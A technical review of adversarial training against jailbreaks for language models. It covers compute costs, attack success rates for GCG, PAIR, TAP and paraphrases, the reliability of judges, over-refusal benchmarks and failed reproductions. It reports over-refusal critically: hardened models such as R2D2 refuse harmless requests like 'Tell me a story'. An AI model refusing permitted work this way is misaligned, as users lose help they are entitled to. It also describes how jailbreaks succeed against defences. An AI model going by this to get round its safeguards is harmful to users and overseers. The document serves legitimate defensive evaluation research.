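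On average, the new method used 29.6% fewer FLOPs than LAT with all weights trained, but it was less robust on every model. The tradeoff was worst on Llama-3.1-8B, where the new method saved 16% of FLOPs but GCG's success rate rose from 2% to 15%. Running LAT with fewer attack steps would also save compute, so the new method is attractive only if it loses less robustness than LAT would with fewer steps. Results on other tasks were mixed. In spam detection on Pythia, GCG succeeded 8% of the time against the new method and 29% against LAT, while both methods did badly in a password-matching task.

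Peak memory was 57% to 74% lower than for LAT, and measured time per update was 13% to 32% lower. For a team whose processors can't hold a full training run, the memory saving may matter more than the number of FLOPs. Training fewer weights does not necessarily reduce the compute needed per update. CAT trained less than 1% of the parameters but used more FLOPs per update than LAT, with ten attack steps to LAT's eight.

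The tests by He et al. don't establish how well the method would protect a chat model. The researchers ran GCG for ten rounds with 128 candidates each, or 1,280 evaluations per example, compared with 256,000 in a standard search. They expect the savings to carry over to models that generate text, because the attack and the update don't depend on the type of output, but they leave robustness to jailbreaks for future work.

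The R2D2 figures from He et al. also aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because they come from a version by Howe et al. that attacks 200 examples at a time and trains on a growing pool of the results. This version took 20 times as many FLOPs per update as CAT on Llama-3.1-8B, but only four to five times as many on the two smaller models.

### Costs outside the training run

Most published costs cover one successful run and leave out the runs used to choose settings. Some methods need more of these than others. *MixAT* trained ten models just to study the mixing share, which at eight A100-hours each took 80 A100-hours for one setting on one model. It also found LAT difficult to tune on Zephyr-7B, because making the model more robust kept making it much less useful. LAT's listed price of $8.30 therefore leaves out an unknown number of earlier runs.

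Testing often takes more compute than training. At 36 minutes per prompt, running GCG on 40 requests takes 24 A100-hours, three times as long as training Zephyr-7B with MixAT. Running it on all 240 HarmBench requests that don't involve copyright would take 144 A100-hours. *MixAT* leaves GCG out of its larger test for this reason.

If a team tries ten settings of MixAT on Zephyr-7B and tests each model with GCG on 40 requests, training takes 80 A100-hours and testing takes 240. At $1.50 an hour, the total is $480, compared with about $12 for the single training run that a paper would report. Testing with PAIR and TAP as well would add the cost of running an attacker model and paying for a hosted judge.

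Xhonneux et al. used at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all their experiments, enough for about 140 CAT runs at the speed measured in *MixAT*. He et al. estimate that their whole project took about 800 GPU-hours, on models no larger than 8 billion parameters. A team that repeats a finished recipe can avoid much of this compute if the settings also suit its own model.

Preparing the attacks can be almost free or very expensive. MixAT's paraphrases cost less than a dollar per run. To select prompts written by a diffusion model, Hu and colleagues collect and judge 100,000 answers before training starts. Bullwinkel and colleagues' method adds the cost of training an attacker and using GPT-4.1 as a judge.

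Adversarial training hardens only one set of weights, so a developer has to repeat it for each new checkpoint. The annual cost therefore depends on how often the developer updates its models as well as on the cost of each run. Adversarial training adds little or nothing to the cost of answering a user, whereas filters and other outside checks often take extra compute for every message. A busy service could soon spend more on these checks than on adversarial training.

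### Larger models

Image researchers faced the same problem on a smaller scale. With an attack of *K* gradient steps, each update of an image classifier takes *K* + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one, so a ten-step attack multiplies training compute by about 11. Ten steps multiply CAPO's passes by only six, because its update already needs two passes for each request without the attack. R2D2 and one-step CAPO both adapt shortcuts that image researchers developed to reduce this compute.

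Larger language models aren't necessarily harder to attack, so developers can't rely on size instead of hardening. Mazeika and colleagues compared models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in six families and found no link between size and robustness within a family, except on requests for copyrighted text. Hardening seems to work on the larger models researchers have tried. On Qwen2.5-32B, the $52.70 MixAT run lowered the at-least-one ASR from 100% to 7.5%, but it also lowered the share of harmless XSTest requests the model answered from 99% to 47%.

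Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to train models with 70 billion parameters or more, and the largest model in *MixAT* has 32 billion. If cost kept growing in proportion to model size, the same MixAT run on a model with a trillion parameters would take about 330 H200-hours and cost about $1,600. This very rough extrapolation assumes that every parameter processes every token and that splitting the model across many processors wastes no time. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, a company that can train such a model could afford embedding attacks on short requests.

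Training an agent against prompt injections probably takes far more compute per attack, because each attempt can take dozens of steps. OpenAI gives no absolute figure for the compute it used to train GPT-Red or to harden GPT-6 Astra. It does report 200,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours for part of Astra's automated red-teaming. That would cost $300,000 at the A100 price in *MixAT*, and it is more than 1,500 times the GPU-hours reported for R2D2.

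## Measuring whether a model has been hardened

Testing a hardened model against strong attacks can take more compute than training it, so researchers often settle for 40 harmful requests. Besides the model itself, the resulting attack success rate depends on the choice of requests, the effort the attack makes, the number of answers and the judge. If an attack obtains *m* answers to each of *n* requests, the rate is

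$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le m} J(x_i, y_{ij}) > \tau\Big]$$

Here *y<sub>ij</sub>* is the *j*th answer to request *x<sub>i</sub>*, *J* is the judge's harmfulness score, and τ is the threshold above which an answer counts as harmful. The term in the sum is 1 if any answer to the request scores above τ and 0 otherwise. Judging more answers per request can therefore only raise the ASR, and a higher τ can only lower it.

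### Requests, effort and sampling

The choice of test requests can reverse which of two models looks more robust. In the *MixAT* tests, the PAIR attack broke the R2D2 model on 3 of 40 HarmBench requests and the released CAT model on 17. On 40 requests from the harmful part of XSTest, PAIR broke R2D2 on 35 and CAT on none. Both models had trained on requests that resemble HarmBench's, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the reversal.

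The same attack can be run with different budgets, so its name alone doesn't show how strong a test was. PAIR made up to 60 attempts per request in *MixAT*, but Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) allowed it only 25 in *Position*, a critique of how researchers evaluate safety. They recommend comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolbox of twelve attacks that supports such comparisons by recording queries, running time and arithmetic operations. The toolbox counts the compute used to find a prompt separately from the compute used to sample answers, because GCG uses nearly all of its compute on the search and Best-of-N uses nearly all of its compute on sampling.

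Most researchers test with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so each prompt gets one fixed answer. Chat services usually sample tokens at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *MixAT* sampled ten answers per prompt from its hardened Llama3-8B model at several temperatures. The average share of harmful answers hardly changed, but at higher temperatures the model was more likely to give at least one harmful answer among the ten, which a single greedy answer can't show.

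Sampling more answers also raises the chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, an attack that produces 60 harmless answers has a 45% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>) of being counted as a success. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report attacks that get many judged attempts separately from attacks that get one.

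### What 40 requests can establish

An attack that succeeds on 2 of 40 requests has an ASR of 5%, but the model's true failure rate on requests of that kind could be quite different. The textbook margin of error works badly near zero. If no attack succeeds, the margin is zero as well, as though 40 requests had proved the model perfectly safe. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every true rate that would make the observed result reasonably likely. With *p̂* for the observed rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

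$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The table applies this formula to the usual 40 requests and to the 240 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyright.

| Observed ASR | Successes out of 40 | 95% interval with 40 requests | 95% interval with 240 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 1.6% |
| 5% | 2 | 1.4% to 16.5% | 2.9% to 8.5% |
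| 15% | 6 | 7.1% to 29.1% | 11.0% to 20.1% |
| 50% | 20 | 35.2% to 64.8% | 43.7% to 56.3% |

A model that fails on 9% of requests would still get through a 40-request test without a failure about 2% of the time. *MixAT* tested a hardened Zephyr-7B model with direct requests, paraphrases, TAP, PAIR and AutoDAN, and none of these attacks succeeded on any of 40 requests. When *MixAT* ran the same five attacks on all 240 requests, at least one succeeded on 16 (6.7%), a failure rate compatible with the perfect score on 40.

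These intervals account only for chance in the choice of requests. *MixAT* reports three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model with the same 40 requests, which succeeded on 17, 7 and 2 of them. The Wilson interval for the first run is 28% to 58%, and the later success rates of 17.5% and 5% fall well below it. Chance acting independently on each request would very rarely produce differences this large, so something probably changed for a whole run at once, but *MixAT* does not identify what.

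Small tests can still detect large effects, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge. Hardening with MixAT cut Zephyr-7B's at-least-one ASR from 100% to 15%, a drop far too large for the choice of requests to explain. Small tests become unreliable when a paper uses them to rank two defences whose results differ by three or four requests.

### Comparing models request by request

Researchers usually test both models on the same requests, so they can use a paired comparison. Some requests break almost any model, and others rarely break any. McNemar's test removes the effect of this shared difficulty by counting only the requests that broke one model and not the other. If the models are equally robust, each of these requests is equally likely to have broken either one.

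Suppose attacks break model A on 20 of 40 requests and model B on 14. A test that treats these as separate samples gives a p-value of 0.17, which is the probability of a gap at least this large between two equally robust models. But if A also failed on all 14 of the requests that broke B, only six requests separate the models, and B did better on every one. Six coin tosses all land the same way with probability

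$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{6} \approx 0.03$$

which is fairly good evidence that B is more robust. If the models had only eight failures in common, 12 requests would have broken A alone and six B alone, and the p-value would be 0.24. The two cases have identical success rates, so readers can't tell them apart unless the researchers publish the result for each request.

Beyer and colleagues re-examined a claim by OpenAI researchers that the company's o1 model refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than earlier models. They estimated from a published graph that o1 answered 232 of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, compared with 222 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.12, so they conclude that the public data don't establish the improvement, though OpenAI's larger internal tests do support it.

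Their test treats o1 and Claude as if they had answered different prompts. By their counts, o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Claude 28. The difference would be significant at the usual 5% level under McNemar's test if at least 13 of o1's 18 were also among Claude's 28, but not if fewer were.

### Errors in the attack code

A faulty attack makes a model look safer than it is. *AdversariaLLM* corrected errors in its GCG code, and the attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose by up to 28% with the same weights, requests and algorithm. One error concerned the whitespace token that starts every Llama 2 reply, which the software removes before displaying the text. If the attack's target omits this token, GCG wastes computation on making the model skip it. On 100 requests, Beyer and colleagues measured a success rate after 250 rounds of 63% with this error and 91% without it. The two works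 share researchers, the attack and the model, so this 28-point gap is probably the same finding as the 28% rise reported in *AdversariaLLM*.

Other errors make attacks look stronger than they are. GCG chooses tokens, but a user can only type text, which software divides into tokens. That software may merge characters where the request meets the suffix, so the model receives different tokens from the ones GCG chose. Older toolboxes check the suffix on its own and miss these merges. Checking the whole conversation ruled out a further 2% of the 750,000 candidates in *AdversariaLLM*, and in some cases up to 15%. At least one such candidate appeared in 94% of runs.

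The model's answers can depend on how the software runs it. Processing prompts of different lengths together is faster, but it can change the output. With the standard code, only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token answers matched the ones it gave when each prompt was run alone. The toolbox's own code raised this to 71%. Some chat templates also insert the current date, so the model may receive a different prompt if a test is repeated a month later.

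To find out how much ordinary choices matter, Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on 100 HarmBench requests against Llama-3.1-8B with six setups that a careful researcher might use:

| Chat template | Filter for impossible tokens | Precision of weights | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's | Strict | 16-bit | 77% |
| Hugging Face's | Strict | 16-bit | 85% |
| Meta's | Standard GCG filter | 16-bit | 78% |
| Meta's | Strict, but allows non-ASCII characters | 16-bit | 73% |
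| Meta's | Strict | 8-bit | 71% |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 47% |

Leaving out the system message clearly matters. The other differences are less certain, because with 100 requests a gap of six or eight points could be chance. The paper attributes a drop of 14 points to 8-bit weights, but it compares the 8-bit run with the run that used Hugging Face's template, so two settings changed. When only the quantisation changes, the drop is six points. *MixAT* also reports slightly lower success rates with quantised weights, so a small real effect is plausible.

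Hardening can also interfere with the measurement. Most of HarmBench's target answers begin with "Sure, here". Beyer and colleagues asked several models for a harmless blog post about a software library and measured the probability each model assigned to this opening. Models hardened with CAT, latent adversarial training or Circuit Breakers assigned it an extremely low probability, presumably because their training had pushed them away from similar openings. An attack that aims for this phrase may therefore fail even when the model would give the same harmful content after a different opening.

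### How far to trust the judge

An automated judge scores the model's answers after an attack, and the result depends on which judge is used. Beyer and colleagues collected 5.27 million answers from 25 models under ten attacks and scored them with two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and the smaller StrongREJECT model. StrongREJECT was consistently stricter, but the gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models, so the choice of judge can change rankings. The gap differed noticeably even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. No human checked these answers, so the comparison doesn't establish which judge was right.

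Human ratings can overturn a conclusion drawn from an automated judge. In the comparison of o1 with Claude, the judge put their refusal rates on harmful requests at about 88% and 79%, a difference very unlikely to be chance. Human raters, who scored Claude less harshly than the judge did, put the rates at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The largest human check so far is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). It put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both directly and using GCG, a version of GCG guided by a judge's scores, Best-of-N and PAIR. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Answers rated 3 or more counted as harmful, even if their instructions would not have worked.

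The paper reports that people rated 1,437 of the answers harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%), so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It also reports that higher ratings were rarer, which fits a harmless majority. If most of the answers were harmless, about 78% of the successes that StrongREJECT had counted in this sample were false.

The researchers then gave four other judges a sample of answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. Moving the threshold did not help. For JailJudge, another of the four, the probability of scoring a random harmful answer above a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 (chance is 0.5) across attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Combining judges did not help much, because they often made the same mistakes.

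The four judges scored near chance on a deliberately difficult set of answers. StrongREJECT had already removed most plain refusals, which any judge recognises, so the judges would be right much more often on everything a model writes. HarmBench's classifier agreed with people 93% of the time in its original validation, and both results can be correct. The audit matters because an ASR counts exactly the answers that a judge has flagged. The audit can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody rated the answers it didn't flag.

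*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. On Gemma-3-1B, this turned Best-of-N from the most successful attack into the least successful. The correction suits an attack that stops at its first flagged answer. If a judge flags *N* answers to the same request, and each is truly harmful with independent probability *q*, the chance that at least one is harmful is

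$$1-(1-q)^N$$

With *q* at 22%, collecting five flagged answers raises this chance to 71%, so the researchers advise collecting several for each request. The gain will be smaller where a judge keeps making the same mistake. On some requests in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

The audit didn't include adversarially trained models, as its researchers point out, so its error rates can't be used to correct the published results for R2D2, CAT or MixAT. Such models may be even harder to judge, because hardening changes how they write. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges wrongly flagged models hardened with Circuit Breakers more often than ordinary ones. Xhonneux and colleagues found the opposite error, with HarmBench's classifier marking as safe several harmful answers to politely worded requests. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone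 who proposes a new attack or defence check about 100 judgements by hand, which takes little time compared with running the attacks.

### At-least-one success rates

Someone who wants a harmful answer can try one attack after another, so a model's average ASR says little about its weakest point. The at-least-one ASR counts a request as broken if any attack in a set *A* succeeds on it. It always lies between two limits:

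$$\max_{a\in A}\text{ASR}_a \;\le\; \text{ASR}_{\text{at least one}} \;\le\; \sum_{a\in A}\text{ASR}_a$$

The share of requests that at least one attack breaks equals its lower limit, the best attack's success rate, when that attack breaks every request the others break. It equals its upper limit, the sum of the attacks' success rates, when no two attacks break the same request.

The measure is useful for models like R2D2, which would look perfectly robust if tested only with GCG. In *MixAT*, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, but paraphrases succeeded on 65% of requests, human-written jailbreaks on 45%, and at least one of seven attacks on 77.5%.

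The result depends heavily on the list of attacks. If the researchers had left out paraphrases and human-written jailbreaks, R2D2's at-least-one ASR could not have exceeded 37.5%, the sum of the other five rates. On the same 40 requests, the hardened Zephyr-7B model in the same paper scores 0% without GCG and human-written jailbreaks, 12.5% with GCG added, and 15% with both. The list also favours MixAT slightly, because it includes the paraphrasing method that MixAT uses in training.

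Adding attacks can only raise the at-least-one ASR, and some of the increase may come from the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly counted 2% of requests as successes for each of seven attacks, independently of the others, a model that never gave a harmful answer would have an at-least-one ASR of 13%.

### Refusing harmless requests

A low attack success rate (ASR) means little without a measure of over-refusal. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered a more polite version of the request. Standard benchmarks had missed this because researchers used the chat template when attacking the model, as a user would, but gave it the benchmark questions as plain text, which put it in a different mode. Xhonneux and colleagues object that a real service can't switch the template off for harmless users. ARC, a set of science questions, can't detect refusals at all because it is scored by comparing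 the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers.

In *MixAT*, turning on the template lowered R2D2's score on the harder part of ARC from 52.9% to 42.1%, and the original Zephyr's from 55.2% to 50.9%. But exam questions show only part of the problem. In tests by Xhonneux and colleagues, R2D2 refused few MMLU questions, probably because they aren't worded like HarmBench's commands.

Xhonneux and colleagues rephrased 40 harmful requests politely. R2D2 complied with only 12.5% of them according to the judge, which missed some harmful answers.

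XSTest is a harder test because its harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" The released CAT model answered 97.5% of the harmless commands but only 50.8% of the XSTest prompts. Beyer and colleagues prefer XSTest to larger sets with ambiguous prompts that a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse, but they consider its 250 prompts too few. They suggest adding 1,306 similar prompts from the CoCoNot data set. Running the extra prompts takes little compute, since each needs only one answer and no attack.

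### Comparing at equal compliance

The table shows *MixAT*'s results on XSTest alongside the at-least-one attack success rate (ASR) across seven attacks. Any answer that isn't a refusal counts toward the XSTest score, however poor it is.

| Training | Zephyr-7B: XSTest answered | Zephyr-7B: ASR | Llama3-8B: XSTest answered | Llama3-8B: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 100% | 98.0% | 90.0% |
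| R2D2 | 33.6% | 77.5% | – | – |
| CAT, retrained | 50.0% | 67.5% | 48.4% | 82.5% |
| LAT, released model | – | – | 63.6% | 40.0% |
| LAT, retrained | 93.2% | 97.5% | 84.4% | 67.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 94.0% | 77.5% | 84.4% | 70.0% |
| MixAT, default | 74.0% | 15.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| MixAT, paraphrases in every batch | 93.6% | 12.5% | – | – |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 56.4% | 7.5% | 47.6% | 15.0% |

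Comparing models by attack success rate (ASR) alone would be misleading. On Llama3-8B, default MixAT has a lower ASR than the released LAT model, but it also refuses far more harmless prompts. Some of its advantage may come from refusing more prompts of every kind, so the two results aren't enough to establish which method is better.

Comparisons are fairer between models that answer about the same share of harmless prompts. Three of the Zephyr models answer 93% to 94% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so over-refusal can't explain the gap in how often attacks succeeded against them. The rate was 97.5% for the LAT model, 77.5% for the one trained only on paraphrases, and 12.5% for the one that MixAT trained with perturbed paraphrases in every batch. On Llama3-8B, the LAT and paraphrase-trained models both answer 84.4% of these prompts, and their attack success rates differ by one request.

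A model that refuses many requests can be compared with a filter that blocks topics at random. If a filter in front of the original Zephyr blocked a random two-thirds of all topics, however the request was worded, the system would answer about a third of XSTest, as R2D2 does, and attacks could succeed on at most a third of harmful requests. Attacks on R2D2 succeeded on 77.5%, so on these two measures it did worse than the random filter would. The comparison is harsh, because the filter would also block two-thirds of ordinary questions, most of which R2D2 still answers.

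Published models rarely have matching refusal rates, but researchers can often match them by scaling one model's LoRA adapters up or down until both models answer the same share of XSTest prompts. They can then attack both. They also need to train each model several times, because XSTest scores can change a lot with the random seed.

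## Repeating a published procedure

A second team can repeat a published result in three ways, and the result may hold up in one but not another. The team can attack the released model again to check the original measurement. It can run the released code and test the resulting model to check the training procedure. Or it can compare the same methods using its own code and attacks, to check whether the method reported as better really is better.

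### Attacking a released model again

Mazeika and colleagues published the weights of their R2D2 model, so every group that downloads them tests the same model. In the results below, PAIR's success rate against R2D2 still ranges from 7.5% to 60% on HarmBench requests and reaches 87.5% on harmful requests from XSTest.

| Source of the PAIR result | Requests | Zephyr-7B, not hardened | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
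| Mazeika and colleagues | Standard requests in HarmBench's test set | 69.2% | 57.2% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, results table | First 40 in the test set | 87.5% | 60.0% |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, text | First 40 in the test set | – | 40% |
| *MixAT* | First 40 without copyright requests | 97.5% | 7.5% |
| *MixAT* | 40 harmful requests from XSTest | 90.0% | 87.5% |

HarmBench reports an overall success rate of 48% for PAIR against R2D2, but that average includes requests for copyrighted text, where PAIR succeeded only 10% of the time. The 57.2% rate on standard requests is the fairer comparison, because the other two groups probably used 40 standard requests, and probably the same ones.

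On that basis, the 60% in the CAT paper's table is a successful repeat. It means 24 of 40 requests succeeded, and about 23 would be expected at a rate of 57.2%. The 40% in the text is less believable. If the true rate were 57.2%, a random set of 40 requests would produce 16 or fewer successes only about 2% of the time. The probability of three or fewer, as reported in *MixAT*, would be below one in a billion, so the choice of requests can't explain that result.

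The choice of final judge can't explain them either, since all three groups used HarmBench's classifier. PAIR also has an internal judge that scores each attempt during the attack, and here the groups did differ. *MixAT* used GPT-4o and required the top score of 10. To save money, Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models in their attacks with Mixtral, an open model, and they warn that this can weaken an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues don't list their PAIR settings.

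But the other results in the table don't fit the explanation that *MixAT* used a weaker attack. Its PAIR attack was the strongest of the three against the unhardened Zephyr, and it broke R2D2 on 35 of 40 requests from XSTest, so the attack code worked, including on this model. Either something went wrong in the one run on HarmBench requests, or this PAIR setup is particularly weak on them.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the direct attacks on R2D2 had a poor run and missed prompts that would have worked. The researchers tested R2D2 with prompts that PAIR had generated to break their retrained CAT model. These succeeded on 20% of requests, while the prompts PAIR generated for R2D2 itself succeeded on 7.5%. For TAP, prompts generated against the unhardened Zephyr succeeded on 25%, and those generated for R2D2 on 15%. An attack that uses its target's replies should normally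 do better than one aimed at a different model. Each difference is only four or five requests, so each is weak evidence on its own. *MixAT* repeated its attacks on three models, not including R2D2, to measure the effect of chance.

The two groups also disagree about other attacks on R2D2, and in both directions:

| Attack on R2D2 | Mazeika and colleagues, standard test requests | *MixAT*, 40 requests |
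|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| PAIR | 57.2% | 7.5% |
| TAP | 78.6% | 15.0% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 5.3% | 45.0% |

The last two rows probably differ because successes were counted differently. HarmBench averages over all the prompts tried for a request, so a request that only one of five paraphrases breaks counts as a fifth of a success. The rates in *MixAT* are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits a count of 40 requests, each considered broken if any of its prompts worked. *MixAT* also used ten paraphrases per request, while HarmBench used five. If each paraphrase had an independent 20.3% chance of success, ten of them would break about 90% of requests. The actual rate of 65% is lower, presumably because paraphrases of the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Both ways of counting are valid, but comparing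 the two rates directly would suggest that R2D2 had become three times as vulnerable to paraphrases.

The results for the released CAT version of Zephyr are more reassuring. Xhonneux and colleagues report attack success rates of 5% for GCG, 0% for AutoDAN and 10% for PAIR, while *MixAT* reports 5%, 2.5% and 42.5%. PAIR's success rate fell as low as 5% in repeated runs on the same model, and was 20.8% on all 240 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyright. The original 10% is well within this spread. GCG and AutoDAN, on which the two groups agree, barely varied across the repeats.

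Two papers report different success rates for the PAIR attack on the released LAT version of Llama3-8B, but a similar improvement over the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues measured a fall from 8.9% to 3.3%, a cut of 63%. *MixAT* reports a fall from 67.5% to 20%, a cut of 70%. The attack in *MixAT* was far stronger against both models. This is a good reason to attack the unhardened model each time with the same code used on the hardened one, even if somebody has already published a figure for it.

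### Training again from released code

*MixAT* compares three released defences with versions trained for the paper from public code. One of these defences, prompt adversarial tuning (PAT), leaves the model's weights unchanged and optimises a fixed piece of text that goes in front of every request.

| Test | CAT on Zephyr-7B: released | Retrained | LAT on Llama3-8B: released | Retrained | PAT on Llama3-8B: released | Retrained |
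|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 40.0% | 25.0% | 22.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% | 37.5% |
| TAP | 42.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| PAIR | 42.5% | 55.0% | 20.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| GCG | 5.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 5.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 52.5% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| At least one attack | 70.0% | 67.5% | 40.0% | 67.5% | 72.5% | 82.5% |
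| XSTest answered | 50.8% | 50.0% | 63.6% | 84.4% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 78.2% | 78.2% | 73.1% | 57.9% | 72.8% | 76.6% |
| MMLU | 54.8% | 54.5% | 58.3% | 55.9% | 56.5% | 57.4% |

CAT reproduced well. The at-least-one rates differ by a single request, though this is partly luck, since repeated attacks on the released model alone gave rates from 40% to 70%. The individual attacks differ by up to 15 points, with some favouring the released model and others the retrained one, as one would expect from chance. The best evidence is in the last three rows, where the scores are almost identical. Those tests involve no attack, and the researchers treat them as deterministic.

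The researchers retrained LAT but "could not reproduce this performance using the provided code". Their model was at least as vulnerable as the released one to every attack, and at least one attack succeeded on 11 more requests. It also scored lower on ARC-Easy, with 57.9% compared with 73.1% for the released LAT model and 79.1% for the original Llama3-8B. This drop is evidence against milder training as the explanation, because milder training should leave a model's other abilities closer to where they started. The retrained model did answer many more of XSTest's harmless prompts, though, which would fit with the researchers having stopped at a milder point on the trade-off between robustness and refusal.

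Their attempts on Zephyr-7B, which had no public LAT model, failed in two ways. With the KL penalty, the model still answered 93.2% of XSTest prompts, but attacks succeeded on 97.5% of harmful requests. With ordinary training on chat answers, attacks succeeded on 52.5%, but the MMLU score dropped to 22.9%, slightly worse than guessing. On Qwen2.5-14B, the KL version worked tolerably, and its ARC-Easy score was only two points below the original model's.

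In the researchers' own attacks, the released LAT model was more robust than the retrained one, so none of this establishes that the published result was wrong. But they couldn't reproduce that robustness by retraining. They report training for 100 updates but not the other settings they used for LAT, so a third team can't tell whether the gap came from the released code, its default options or the researchers' choices.

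PAT falls somewhere between the two. At least one attack succeeded on four more requests with the retrained prompt than with the released one, though individually some attacks succeeded more often and others less. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

### How much chance contributes

Two models trained with identical settings will differ because of the random seed, and two attacks on one model will differ because the attacks are random as well. *MixAT* measured both for its own method on Zephyr-7B:

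| Measure | Three models with different seeds, attacked once each | One model, attacked three times |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 2.5%, 0%, 7.5% | 0%, 2.5%, 2.5% |
| GCG | 10%, 12.5%, 7.5% | 12.5%, 17.5%, 15% |
| At least one attack | 12.5%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 12.5%, 17.5%, 15% |
| XSTest answered | 88.4%, 74.0%, 62.8% | – |
| Average of three exam benchmarks | 64.4%, 63.8%, 64.2% | – |

The three identical rates in the first column look like perfect reproducibility, and the paper reports their standard deviation as 0.00. They are a coincidence. Each seed's model went through one random attack run, so the spread between seeds includes the spread between attacks:

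$$s^2_{\text{observed}} \approx s^2_{\text{training}} + s^2_{\text{attack}}$$

Attacks on a single model already vary by 2.5 points, so the true spread between retrained models can't be zero. For GCG, the standard deviation is 2.5 points in both columns, so the seed accounts for none of it. On XSTest, by contrast, the model answers without randomness, so the whole standard deviation of 12.8 points comes from training.

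With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one, if the scores follow a normal distribution. The table can show that XSTest scores depend heavily on the seed, but only roughly how heavily.

The researchers also noticed that very robust and very weak models give steadier results than those in between. Simple probability predicts this. Suppose request *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of breaking in any one run, independently of the others, and *p̄* is the average over *n* requests. The standard deviation of the success rate between runs is then

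$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

The limit on the right is largest when *p̄* is 50%, at 7.9 points for 40 requests, and shrinks towards zero as *p̄* approaches 0% or 100%. On the CAT model, paraphrases and TAP varied by 8.8 and 10.4 points, only a little more than the 7.9-point maximum. PAIR varied by 19.1 points, so it has some further source of variation that affects a whole run at once. PAIR also produced the worst disagreement over R2D2.

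Random seeds are unlikely to explain the failure to reproduce LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues trained three Llama3-8B models and report a GCG success rate of 0.9% with a standard error of 0.2. This implies a standard deviation between models of about 0.35 points (0.2 × √3), compared with 1.7 for PAIR and 3.6 for prefilling. The retrained model's GCG rate was 17.5 points above the released model's. The two groups ran different tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but this gap is far larger than the variation between seeds.

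Exam scores give a more direct check. Averaged over ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, the released and retrained CAT models differ by 0.3 points, the same as the standard deviation between seeds of *MixAT*. The two LAT models differ by 8.9 points. A team that retrains a published model could run these benchmarks first, because they take little compute compared with an attack. A gap that large would show that the procedure differs somewhere. A match is weaker evidence, since two models can score equally well on these benchmarks and still refuse different requests.

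How much results vary between seeds also depends on the procedure. When Bullwinkel and colleagues left out the initial attacker training, their runs varied so much that a single retraining could give almost any result.

It is sometimes unclear which model a published result describes. *MixAT* includes a Zephyr model trained on paraphrases alone. In the main results, direct requests succeed against it 17.5% of the time and PAIR succeeds 15% of the time. In two appendix tables, the corresponding rates are 25% and 32.5%. Chance might explain the difference for PAIR, but a direct request involves no search, and a model that always picks its most probable token should answer it the same way every time. The appendix results probably come from a second training run or different generation settings, reported under the same model name.

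### Whether the better method still wins

Exact scores matter less if different groups at least agree on which method is better. Both Xhonneux and colleagues and *MixAT* tested the released R2D2 model and the released CAT version of Zephyr:

| Test | Xhonneux and colleagues: R2D2 | CAT | *MixAT*: R2D2 | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% | 10% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| GCG | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Harmless commands answered | 42.5% | 99% | 30% | 97.5% |
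| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.74 | 5.51 | 5.02 | 5.55 |

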